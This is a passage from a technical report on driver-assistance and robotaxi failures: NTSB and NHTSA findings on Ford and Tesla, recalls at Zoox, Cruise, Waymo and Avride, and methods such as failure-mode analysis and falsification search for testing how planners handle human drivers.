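The NTSB also found a problem with what drivers could know about the Mach-E. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control doesn't slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because mistaking a sign or a bridge for a stopped car would cause sudden braking in fast traffic. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph rule. A driver who had watched the car slow behind moving traffic for months would have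 had little reason to expect the limit.

The NTSB included distraction and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both crashes, along with impairment in Philadelphia, and listed limits of Ford's systems as contributing factors. These findings are strong evidence of how supervision can fail, since the investigators had the recorded eye movements for San Antonio, but two crashes can't show how often it fails. Carmakers' crash reports to NHTSA can't show this either, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla accounted for about 85% of the Level 2 incidents reported between July 2021 and December 2025, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum.

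AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford told Reuters it would give the NTSB's recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers. Newsday reports that Ford says BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The San Antonio data make the monitoring claim hard to accept for the version in these cars.

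Tesla's driver assistance raises the opposite problem, in which the car fails to warn the driver. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone, and Tesla built software to detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade their images. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In Li and colleagues' terms, the monitoring requirement had failed, and no value of T helps if the controller can't detect the event that should trigger the warning.

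Tesla concluded that an updated version of the software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars to examine whether the system warns drivers early enough to respond. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would decide whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. A letter in NHTSA's file on the earlier stage of the investigation contains a question for Tesla about how promoting FSD to drowsy drivers fits with its rule that drivers must stay attentive at all times.

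Eye-tracking improves on steering-wheel sensors because it can detect a driver whose hands are on the wheel but who is looking at the floor. The next improvement is to add up short glances away from the road. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, already requires this for its top safety ratings. The NTSB asked Ford to do the same in new cars, and to distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, according to ArcaMax. The monitoring system will then have to estimate whether a driver who is looking away could take over in time.

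## Tracing a wrong assumption to a crash

An engineer can find out how a planner could hurt someone by taking its six assumptions about drivers one at a time and working out what the car would do if that assumption were false. This adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established way of tracing each fault in a part to its effect on the whole machine, by treating the assumptions as the parts.

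The engineer first rewrites the assumption as a claim specific enough to check against recordings. For example, the engineer might replace the vague "Drivers are aware of the car" with "Drivers start braking within one second of the car crossing the lane line." The engineer then describes a driver who doesn't fit the claim, such as someone reading a message, and works out what the software would predict for that driver, which plan it would choose and what would happen on the road. Finally, the engineer identifies the pattern that such drivers would leave in the car's logs.

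The calculation for the road often shows how wrong an assumption has to be before it matters. Suppose the automated car merges g metres ahead of a driver who is closing at v metres per second, and then holds its speed. If the driver does nothing for t seconds and then brakes at b, they avoid a collision only when

g − v × t > v² / (2b)

With a gap of 25 metres, a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², the driver has to respond within 1.7 seconds to avoid a crash. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the driver has 4.6 seconds. The faster merge is therefore safe only if almost every driver responds within 1.7 seconds, and the operator can check the logs for how many do.

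The table applies the procedure to a planner that merges into traffic.

| Assumption | Violation | Wrong prediction | Plan and result on the road | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | The driver must reach an exit that no feature represents | The driver will brake to keep a comfortable distance | The car merges, the driver speeds up, and they collide side to side | Errors cluster at particular places, such as exits and bus stops, and mostly go the same way |
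| Rationality | The driver misjudges the gap or panics | The driver will almost certainly take the best action | The car leaves no room for any other action | Actions given a 1% probability happen much more than 1% of the time, with no consistent direction |
| Awareness | The driver is looking at a phone | The driver will start braking as the merge begins | The gap closes, and the driver brakes very late or hits the car | A long delay between the car's first visible movement and the driver's response |
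| Response | The driver expects the automated car to back off | The driver will give way | Both go, or both wait | The driver speeds up just after the car moves, or both repeatedly start and stop |
| Stability | Drivers have learned that this car always brakes | Drivers will yield as often as in the training data | The car enters gaps that close more and more often | The yielding rate drifts over time or differs between cities |
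| Isolation | A lorry is close behind the driver | The driver is free to brake | The driver holds speed and hits the car, or brakes and the lorry hits the driver | Errors occur mainly when a third vehicle is close or something blocks the view |

The engineer needs logs of ordinary encounters as well as crashes, because crashes are too rare to show most of these patterns. The signs also overlap, since a distracted driver and one who refuses to yield both hold their speed. The same procedure works for the driver in the car's own seat, with a takeover request in place of the merge.

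### The Zoox crash of 8 April 2025

An unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, hit a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025). Manufacturers write these reports, so they are good evidence of what a company admits but not independent investigations.

The problem arose when a Zoox vehicle was travelling above 40 mph and another car edged out of a driveway toward its lane, then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would continue into the lane. The planner based its path on that prediction, and the Zoox vehicle could not respond in time when the other car remained stopped.

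A Reuters article by David Shepardson gives the company's account of the manoeuvre, which the recall report doesn't describe. The software predicted that the passenger car would move forward, so the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right. Instead, the passenger car yielded by stopping and stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Nobody was injured.

The software in Google's 2016 bus collision wrongly predicted that a driver would yield, whereas the robotaxi's software in Las Vegas wrongly predicted that a driver would not. Even the seemingly cautious prediction that other people will take the right of way implies that they will leave the space they occupy. The robotaxi probably steered right because its software predicted that the passenger car would leave that space. Slowing down within the lane would have relied much less on an accurate prediction.

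Speed makes this kind of mistake harder to correct. At 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, each second spent on a wrong prediction uses up 17.9 metres. Stopping at 6 m/s² then takes

17.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 27 metres

Suppose the point of conflict is 40 metres ahead (an invented figure, since the report gives no distances). If the car brakes after a one-second delay, it reaches that point at about 7 m/s. After a delay of a second and a half, it arrives at about 13 m/s. At 25 mph, a car that brakes after a one-second delay stops within 22 metres, 18 metres short of the point of conflict.

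Zoox used a speed limit of this kind while it looked for the cause. It paused all driverless operations after the crash. On 10 April, after confirming through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, it resumed them in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph, excluding the faster Las Vegas routes. The next day it confirmed the root cause, wrote a software update and began testing it in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers. It reported the crash to NHTSA on 13 April and verified the update on 15 April. By 17 April the affected vehicles on public roads had the new software, and operations resumed everywhere. Zoox's safety committee met on 17 and 23 April and decided to file the recall, which covered 270 vehicles.

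Zoox repaired the software within nine days of the crash, which is quick, and the interim limit was sensible because it reduced the danger before anyone had fully explained the error. But the affected software had been on public roads since August 2024, and more than eight months of testing and driving had not led Zoox to fix the problem. The report describes the update only as addressing the issue, so an outsider can't tell whether Zoox corrected the prediction, lowered its confidence or made the planner leave more room.

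A company can use its logs to check whether its software is overconfident. Suppose the software has encountered 200 creeping cars and gave each a 95% probability of proceeding. If that estimate is right, about 10 of the cars should have stopped. If 40 stopped, the real probability of proceeding is nearer 80%, and the planner has been taking four times the risk it calculated. The crash alone can't establish overconfidence, because even a well-calibrated 95% prediction is wrong 1 time in 20.

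### Misjudging drivers and misjudging vehicles

Some earlier recalls for wrong predictions resulted from errors about what a driver intended to do but had not yet shown. Others resulted from errors about how a vehicle moves, which depends on its shape, its connections to other vehicles and what it is already doing.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, recalled 80 vehicles in 2022 after its software wrongly predicted what another driver would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), a Cruise car was turning left across traffic on 3 June when an oncoming vehicle approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the oncoming vehicle would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the junction. The oncoming vehicle instead left the turning lane, went straight on and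 hit the rear right side of the Cruise car. Gizmodo reported that the crash injured two people.

The police report named the other vehicle as the party most at fault, but a planner still has to allow for drivers who break lane rules. The vehicle's speed was also a clue to whether it would turn. On a corner with a radius of 15 metres, tyres that can provide 8 m/s² of sideways grip allow a speed of only about 11 m/s. A driver braking at 6 m/s² needs about 17 metres to slow from 40 mph to that speed, so a driver still doing 40 mph any closer to the corner can't make the turn. The filing doesn't record how far away the vehicle was when the Cruise car braked, but a check like this can sometimes rule out an intention that the lane markings suggest.

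Cruise reported that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 1 in 26,000 turns. Cruise disabled these turns across its fleet and reduced its operating area, then gradually brought them back after a software update on 6 July.

The 2023 Cruise recall is harder to classify, though it was mostly about how a vehicle moves. On 23 March, an articulated San Francisco bus, with two sections joined by a flexible link, pulled out of a stop ahead of a Cruise car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software had detected both sections before the rear one hid the front. When the bus slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and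 hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

The software didn't have to guess that the bus driver had chosen to slow down, because the visible half of the bus was already slowing and the two halves have to move together. Of the six assumptions, isolation is the closest match, because the planner treated its estimate of a hidden object as an observation. A software release on 12 January had introduced the fault. Cruise installed a new version on all affected vehicles two days after the crash and recalled 300 of them.

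Waymo's 2024 recall of 444 vehicles is a clearer case. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and made contact with the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car did the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both contacts occurred at low relative speeds and caused no injuries. Waymo (2024) attributed its cars' wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

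Nobody was driving the pickup, so a better model of human goals or attention would not have helped. The second contact also shows why a large fleet gives little protection against this kind of error. Every car with the same software will probably make the same mistake in the same situation until the company changes the software or keeps its cars out of that situation.

Engineers can check a motion error against geometry and reproduce it on a test track with a real tow truck. Correcting the prediction then fixes the problem for all vehicles joined in that way. But even with a perfect model of intention, a driver in a turning lane might still go straight, so the plan must also allow for that.

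### Recalls since late 2025

A change to how Waymo's software predicted other road users' intentions led to a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Waymo cars have features that keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release on 20 August, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes started moving again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to the new prediction method, which led the software to calculate that the car was blocking the bus. The planner then moved the car out of the way.

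The features had existed before without causing this behaviour, so an engineer testing them separately from the new predictions might have found nothing wrong. Waymo found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. A hazard analysis should look for this kind of change in logged behaviour. Waymo knew of no collisions but counted 12 related traffic citations.

Waymo distributed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy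 date. Either the fix was incomplete, or Waymo correctly identified one cause but missed others that produce the same behaviour.

The 2026 recall of 223 Avride cars is closer to the merging problem. Avride is a start-up that offers rides through Uber in Dallas, and its cars could move into a neighbouring lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving enough room. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the cause as software that may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". NHTSA had opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. The agency thought the cars' performance might indicate both inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence, according to *NHTSA Opens Probe into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (Shepardson, 2026).

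Avride had an employee on board to take over, but according to the filing, the car could move sideways with too little warning for that person to prevent a collision. The company restricted lane changes and blocked them when the software identified a potential conflict. It later added a collision warning for the employee. The restrictions should help when the software detects a conflict, but it may miss one if it is confident in a wrong prediction. The last of the restrictions was in place by 27 April, months before Avride's safety team formally identified the condition in August.

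Waymo's November 2026 recall of 4,488 vehicles involved a car's response to an officer directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and the encounter ended in a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop and that it moved forward when the junction looked clear. If that account is right, the software gave too little weight to an instruction from someone it could no longer see. A table about merging drivers wouldn't cover this case well, so a hazard analysis for busy junctions needs rows for police officers and other people who direct traffic.

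### When human drivers misjudge the automated car

Human drivers also predict what the automated car will do. A driver who follows closely assumes that the car ahead won't brake hard without a visible reason. That assumption fails if the automated car brakes for a hazard that exists only in its software's predictions.

Suppose an automated car and the human-driven car behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the human takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 7 metres and the cars don't collide. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the human's car hits it with a closing speed of 9 m/s. Following so closely is partly the human's fault, but the planner can measure the distance and allow for it.

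Two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles in April 2024. Zoox told NHTSA that in Las Vegas, its vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed from one side of its lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle. Both riders were injured, according to Shepardson.

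In the San Francisco crash, the software mispredicted the motorcyclist, and the motorcyclist probably couldn't predict its response. Hard braking seems safe if a planner checks only for collisions ahead, but here it caused a collision from behind. Zoox argued that these situations were not severe or likely enough to be a safety defect, but it recalled 258 vehicles in 2025. It reported no repeat of either problem after April 2024.

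Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles for unexpected braking in 2024. NHTSA's investigation began with three reports of rear-end collisions, all involving cars with a safety driver on board. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) records Cruise's claim that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did, but doesn't give the rates. Even if the claim is true, an automated car may brake in different situations than a human would, and drivers behind are more likely to be surprised by braking they don't understand.

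Standoffs are harder to measure because two drivers who each wait for the other cause no damage, and NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes. No public source appears to count standoffs involving automated cars. Illegal behaviour can also be missing from crash reports when nobody is hit. NHTSA opened its Waymo school-bus investigation, for example, after a media report of a single incident.

A standoff can still end with both cars setting off at once. Suppose an automated car and a human driver are waiting at a junction, and each independently has a 20% chance of setting off in any given second. Each second, there is a 32% chance that exactly one goes and a 4% chance that both do. The average wait is therefore about 2.8 seconds, and 1 standoff in 9 ends with both going at once. If the automated car never goes first, the two never start together, but the average wait rises to 5 seconds. People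 who notice that the car always yields may exploit it, as they have exploited cautious cars in simulators.

Attempts to avoid obstructing others can create new hazards. Zoox recalled 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists 62 instances between late August and early December and no collisions. One cause was "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic", but others included mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected route changes, so the 62 instances aren't a count of standoffs or near-standoffs.

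### What one crash can prove

The filing on Cruise's braking recall names three possible causes: a wrong prediction of the vehicle behind, sensors that became less precise at close range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. All three would look the same from the following car. The official summary of Cruise's 2022 left-turn recall also leaves the cause open. According to the summary, as quoted in Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022), the software could predict a path incorrectly "or be insufficiently reactive" when another vehicle changed course.

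Nobody could have inferred the cause of one of the Austin school-bus incidents from the car's movements. The car stopped and asked a remote assistance agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out, according to the NTSB. To a bystander, this would have looked like the fault in Waymo's recall, but changing the prediction software wouldn't correct the agent's wrong answer.

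Public crash reports usually describe how the vehicles moved. In one from December 2025, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an Avride car in Dallas tried to change lanes while a heavy truck in the next lane went straight, and the car's front right side hit the truck. The software may have predicted that the truck would slow, misjudged its length or failed to detect it, and the reported movements fit all three explanations.

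A driver's movements may reveal little about why the driver acted that way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a driver holds a steady speed and hits a merging car, and investigators start with three equally likely explanations: the driver hadn't seen the car, expected it to back off, or refused to let it in. Drivers would hold a steady speed 90% of the time in the first case, 70% in the second and 50% in the third. The steady speed therefore raises the probability that the driver hadn't seen the car only from 33% to 43%. If phone records then show that the driver was using a phone, and this happens in 60% of cases where drivers haven't seen the car and 5% of the others, the probability rises to 90%.

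To tell these explanations apart, investigators need the software's predictions at each moment before the crash, with their probabilities, and the plans it rejected. They also need the original sensor data, a record of what was hidden from the sensors, the software version and any messages to remote staff. Evidence about the other driver can come from an interview, phone records and the data recorder in that driver's car, which may hold the car's speed and braking in the last few seconds before the crash. Near-misses help show whether an error is part of a pattern. Avride reviewed its incidents together with near-miss records and data on when its employees took control.

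With the full logs, engineers can rerun the encounter and replace the prediction with what the other driver did. If the planner then avoids the crash, the prediction was probably at fault. Otherwise, the fault lies in the planning or control, or the collision was already unavoidable. Engineers can also change one assumption at a time, for example by delaying the modelled driver's awareness by two seconds or adding the lorry behind, and see which change makes the recorded response likely.

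Several different changes may prevent the crash equally well in a rerun. The rerun also becomes less reliable once the automated car's new path differs visibly from the old one, because the other driver might have reacted differently. Cruise told NHTSA that its updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the 2022 collision. That may well be true, but the recording shows only how the speeding driver responded to a car that had stopped in the junction.

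## Searching for driver behaviour that defeats the planner

Falsification lets engineers look for a planner's wrong assumptions before anyone is in danger, whereas rerunning a crash can expose them only afterwards. Engineers search a simulation for driver behaviour that makes the system violate its safety requirement. They first have to decide which behaviour to allow, because a driver who sets out to ram the automated car will defeat any planner. A search without limits therefore always succeeds and gives the designer nothing to fix.

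Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, consider only drivers who resemble the planner's driver model. For the interaction-aware planner built on two nested optimisations, they check whether a driver whose true reward always lies within δ of the learned reward could cause a collision. The smallest δ that allows a collision measures how accurate the driver model has to be.

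### From infinitely many drivers to one inequality

Write R_H for the learned reward and R_T for the driver's true reward, both added up over the planning horizon. The error bound δ means that

|R_H(x, a, h) − R_T(x, a, h)| < δ for every x, a and h

R_T doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the planner's five features. It may include something the designers left out, such as an exit the driver must reach, or describe someone more aggressive than the driver in the recordings.

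The planner first computes its plan a* as usual, on the assumption that the driver will make the predicted best response h*. The search then keeps a* fixed and looks for the human controls h that give the car the lowest reward R_A, provided that h is the best response for some true reward within δ of R_H. Taken literally, this means searching through infinitely many reward functions and solving for the best response to each. The paper's main theorem avoids that work. It states that h qualifies exactly when

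R_H(h) > R_H(h*) − 2δ

With x and a* fixed, the search only has to consider human actions whose learned reward is less than 2δ below the optimum.

The proof has two directions. Suppose that h is the best response for some true reward within δ of the learned one. Then R_T(h) ≥ R_T(h*), because the driver would otherwise have chosen h*. Applying the error bound once at h and once at h* gives

R_H(h) > R_T(h) − δ ≥ R_T(h*) − δ > R_H(h*) − 2δ

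Now suppose instead that h satisfies the inequality. To show that some admissible driver would choose it, the proof builds one, by adding δ to the learned reward of h and subtracting δ from the learned reward of every other action. For h this gives

R_T(h) = R_H(h) + δ > R_H(h*) − δ

and for any other action h′

R_T(h′) = R_H(h′) − δ ≤ R_H(h*) − δ

so h is this driver's best response. (The constructed reward differs from the learned one by exactly δ, while the bound requires less than δ. A slightly smaller shift closes the gap, because the inequality is strict.)

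For example, suppose the learned reward is 1.00 for yielding and 0.80 for not yielding. Not yielding becomes admissible when 0.80 > 1.00 − 2δ, or δ > 0.10. At δ = 0.12, a driver could value not yielding at almost 0.92 and yielding at just over 0.88, and would hold speed. At δ = 0.08, every admissible driver values not yielding at less than 0.88 and yielding at more than 0.92, so they all yield.

The final inequality no longer contains the true reward, so it also covers a driver who has exactly the learned reward but makes a mistake that loses less than 2δ of reward. One search tests the goals, stability and rationality assumptions together, though a collision isn't enough to tell which of them was wrong. The search is a weaker test of the awareness assumption, because a driver who is looking at a phone and carries on as before is covered only if carrying on scores within 2δ of the best response.

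### Estimating the error bound from comparisons

Nobody can observe a driver's true reward, so the researchers estimated δ by showing a person pairs of simulated drives and asking which was better. Suppose the learned reward gives drive A 0.6 and drive B 0.9. If the person prefers A, the true reward must differ from the learned one by more than 0.3 in A's favour. If the person prefers B, any difference in A's favour is smaller than 0.3.

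Write e for the true reward of a drive minus its learned reward, and χ for e_A − e_B. Each comparison sets a threshold

r = R_H(B) − R_H(A)

and the answer shows whether χ was above or below it. Now sort the M thresholds from lowest to highest, and let p_i be the probability that χ is below the i-th threshold. The method chooses the p_i that make the answers most probable, by maximising

Σ log p_i (over answers "below") + Σ log(1 − p_i) (over answers "above")

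subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_M, since χ can't be less likely to fall below a higher threshold.

Some answers will come out of order, and the method then gives neighbouring thresholds the same probability. Five invented answers show how.

| Threshold r | Answer | Path | Estimated probability that χ < r |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | above | right | 0 |
| −0.1 | below | up | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | above | right | 0.5 |
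| 0.2 | below | up | 1 |
| 0.4 | below | up | 1 |

The answers can be drawn as a path on squared paper that goes one step right for each "above" and one step up for each "below". Here the path runs from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2) to (2, 3). A string pulled tight underneath it follows the lower edge of the path's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains the path, and bends at (1, 0) and (2, 1). On each straight stretch, the best estimate of p is the rise divided by the sum of the rise and the run, which gives 0, then 0.5, then 1. Sadigh and colleagues prove that this method always solves the optimisation. Sorting the thresholds takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of answers.

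With the distribution of χ in hand, the designer picks δ so that

P(|χ| > 2δ) < ε

where ε is the error the designer will tolerate. The theorem still holds if 2δ limits only the differences between errors, because the proof only ever compares two drives. The distribution of χ can therefore supply 2δ directly.

### The two collision thresholds

In a simulated lane change, the cars stayed apart when the human followed the learned reward exactly. The search found a riskier encounter at δ = 0.025 and a collision at δ = 0.15, above the collision threshold of 0.11. In a simulated intersection crossing, the cars came closer at δ = 0.015 and collided at δ = 0.05, above a threshold of 0.025. These results come from only two starting positions. Each search took about 0.25 seconds on average, so one processor could examine more than 300,000 starting positions a day.

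A threshold of 0.025 means that the learned reward of a colliding drive at the crossing was only 0.05 below that of the best response. For the lane change, the difference was 0.22. The learning method assumes that a drive's probability is proportional to exp(reward). If the tests kept the reward on its learned scale, then under the driver model the colliding drive is 95% as likely as the predicted response at the crossing, and 80% as likely in the lane change. The planner did not account for this because it considers only the best response.

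The researchers used 100 comparisons to choose δ = 0.1. At that value, the crossing fails and the lane change passes by a margin of 0.01.

The confidence level for the choice of δ = 0.1 is unclear. The paper gives a "confidence level of ε = 0.74", but elsewhere it defines ε as the tolerated error and 1 − ε as the confidence. The bound therefore covers either 74% or 26% of pairs of drives. Sadigh's thesis repeats the sentence without clarifying it.

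The lane change looks fragile even on the favourable reading. If χ follows a bell curve centred on zero and 74% of pairs lie within 0.2, then 99% lie within about 0.46. Covering those pairs would need a δ of 0.23, twice the threshold for the lane change. The lane change would pass only if the designer asked for less than about 78% coverage, or about 28% on the unfavourable reading.

### Where the search is too harsh and where it is too lenient

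Holding the car's plan fixed makes the result too pessimistic in most encounters. A real planner would replan and might brake once the driver departed from the prediction, while the car in the search keeps to its original plan. The constructed driver is also too harsh a test, because it gives a bonus to one exact sequence of steering and pedal movements and penalises every other sequence, however similar. People's preferences presumably change more smoothly, so some of the collisions that the theorem allows may correspond to no real driver. Careless answers to the comparisons also make the result too pessimistic. The method assumes that people always answer according to their true reward, so a wrong click counts as evidence of a large error and raises δ.

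Other simplifications make the result too optimistic. The solver can stop at a local optimum and miss a driver action that is worse for the car. Sadigh and colleagues suspect this happened in the crossing, where the curve of the car's reward against δ has bumps. Raising δ only adds actions to the search, so the lowest possible reward cannot rise. Wherever the curve rises, the solver must have missed an action already available at a smaller δ. The true thresholds may be lower than 0.11 and 0.025, which matters for a lane change that passed by a margin of 0.01.

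The bound itself is also optimistic, because the theorem needs δ to hold for every possible drive, while the comparisons show only how often it holds for pairs like those the person saw. A falsifier picks the most harmful drive rather than a random one, and the learned reward may well be least accurate for near-crashes because the recordings contain few of them. Comparisons from one person also can't show how much drivers differ.

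A search over one fixed plan can miss real failures as well as report false ones. For example, a driver might slow down, wait for the car to start merging, then change their mind and speed up. The danger comes from a plan the car makes after the driver slows, so the search won't find it.

Two simplifications could bias the result in either direction. First, the cars are moving points with no limits on tyre grip, so the human's car may swerve more sharply than real tyres allow, but the automated car also follows its plan perfectly. Second, the estimate of δ relies on people's stated preferences. Someone who prefers to watch a cautious drive may not drive cautiously, so the estimate could be too large or too small.

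The search works on a plan from any source, including a neural network, so in principle it could test end-to-end systems. The designer would still have to learn a driver reward separately, and the result would depend on a driver model that the planner never used.

### Scoring how close a run came to failure

The search described so far minimises the car's own reward and counts a negative total as a collision. That reward also includes progress, so a driver who merely delays the car lowers it too. Temporal-logic falsification avoids mixing the two. The engineer writes the safety requirement as a formula about what must always or eventually happen, and software computes a robustness score ρ for each simulated run. For the requirement that the gap must always exceed 2 metres, the score is

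ρ = the smallest value of (gap − 2) during the run

If the gap shrinks to 2.5 metres, ρ is 0.5 and the car has passed. At 1.5 metres, ρ is −0.5 and the car has failed. If something must happen at some point during the run, the score is the largest value reached. If two requirements must both hold, the score is the lower of their two scores. Unlike a plain pass or fail, the score can guide a search before it has found a failure, because a drop in the score means the latest change to the driver's behaviour brought the car closer to failing.

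Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, used this score to test a planner that changes lanes in front of a human driver. The car had to avoid collisions, stay within the two lanes and complete the lane change before a deadline. When the simulated human could accelerate up to the car's physical limit, the search found that the human could speed up and block the manoeuvre until the deadline passed.

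The researchers then limited the human driver to accelerations that people plausibly use. They trained a classifier to draw a boundary that kept recorded American driving inside and, as far as possible, left out the behaviour that had defeated the planner. They searched again inside the boundary, gave any new failures to the classifier, and repeated the cycle. After four rounds the search found no failures, and the researchers declared the planner verified. When they removed the planner's collision-avoidance rule, the search found a crash, so the boundary hadn't made failure impossible.

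"Verified" is too strong a word for this result, because the search tool samples possible behaviours and can miss some. The procedure is also somewhat circular, since it classifies behaviour as implausible partly because that behaviour defeats the planner. The only protection is that the boundary may never exclude a recorded action, so a dangerous habit missing from the recordings can still be classified as implausible.

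Chen and colleagues provide a theorem about how much human behaviour the boundary leaves out. If a simple version of the classifier uses ten features and 10,000 independent snapshots of driving, the chance that it excludes more than 0.3% of human actions is below 1 in 5,000. That is a good guarantee about typical driving, but 0.3% is thirty times the failure rate allowed in the earlier merge example. Not every excluded action would defeat the planner, however. The theorem also assumes independent snapshots, and those from a single drive are far from independent.

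Another attempt to separate human from non-human driving shows how hard it is to draw a useful boundary. In *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019) fitted rules of normal driving to 556 recorded trips through an intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The recordings satisfied a rule against speeding only when the researchers raised the limit to 25.5 m/s, about 60% above the posted 35 mph. They then used falsification to generate thousands of drives that broke the fitted rules, as examples of non-human behaviour.

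The resulting classifiers were more than 99% accurate, but the researchers suspect the task was too easy. Their artificial drivers could go from braking at 6 m/s² to accelerating at 3 m/s² between one half-second and the next, which people don't do. A classifier trained on such crude examples can still accept driving that is only moderately strange. In some situations it put no limit on the human's braking beyond what the car could physically do.

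### Writing a scene as a program

Each of these searches starts from a scene that someone has to choose. Scenic is a programming language for describing a family of scenes. A short program might place a car somewhere in a lane, another car 5 to 8 metres behind it, and a third at an angle, and each run draws exact positions from those ranges. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that takes such a program, runs the scenes in a simulator and scores the results. It can draw scenes at random or use earlier scores to choose the next one.

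In one simulated test, an automated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The search could change the position of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The search found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. No driver did anything unusual, so a search limited to driver behaviour would have missed the fault.

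Dreossi and colleagues also re-created a real crash from March 2017 in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving Uber was going straight through an intersection when a human driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other until just before the impact. The Scenic program reproduced the blocked view and varied the starting positions. In some runs the car going straight kept its speed, and in others it braked hard after a warning from a simulated "smart intersection". By comparing runs, the researchers could work out how early such a warning must arrive to reliably prevent the collision.

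This turns one accident into a test of thousands of similar ones, but it barely tests the driver model. The turning driver followed an ideal path computed from map data and never reacted to the other car. The results apply to a driver who doesn't see the other car, not to one who hesitates halfway or speeds up to clear the junction.

The same method would suit the Zoox crash of April 2025. A program could vary the robotaxi's speed from 25 to 45 mph, how far the other car edges out of the driveway, and when that car stops. The toolkit records the features of every failing scene in a table and can search for features the scenes share. If all the failures occurred above 40 mph, as Zoox found, that should be obvious from the table before a crash happens.

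### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search that finds the worst possible collision may find one that almost never happens. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for collision-avoidance systems in aircraft, looks for the most likely failure instead. The engineer supplies a model that gives a probability for each action of the simulated road users. Among all the sequences of actions that end in a failure, the software looks for the one with the highest value of

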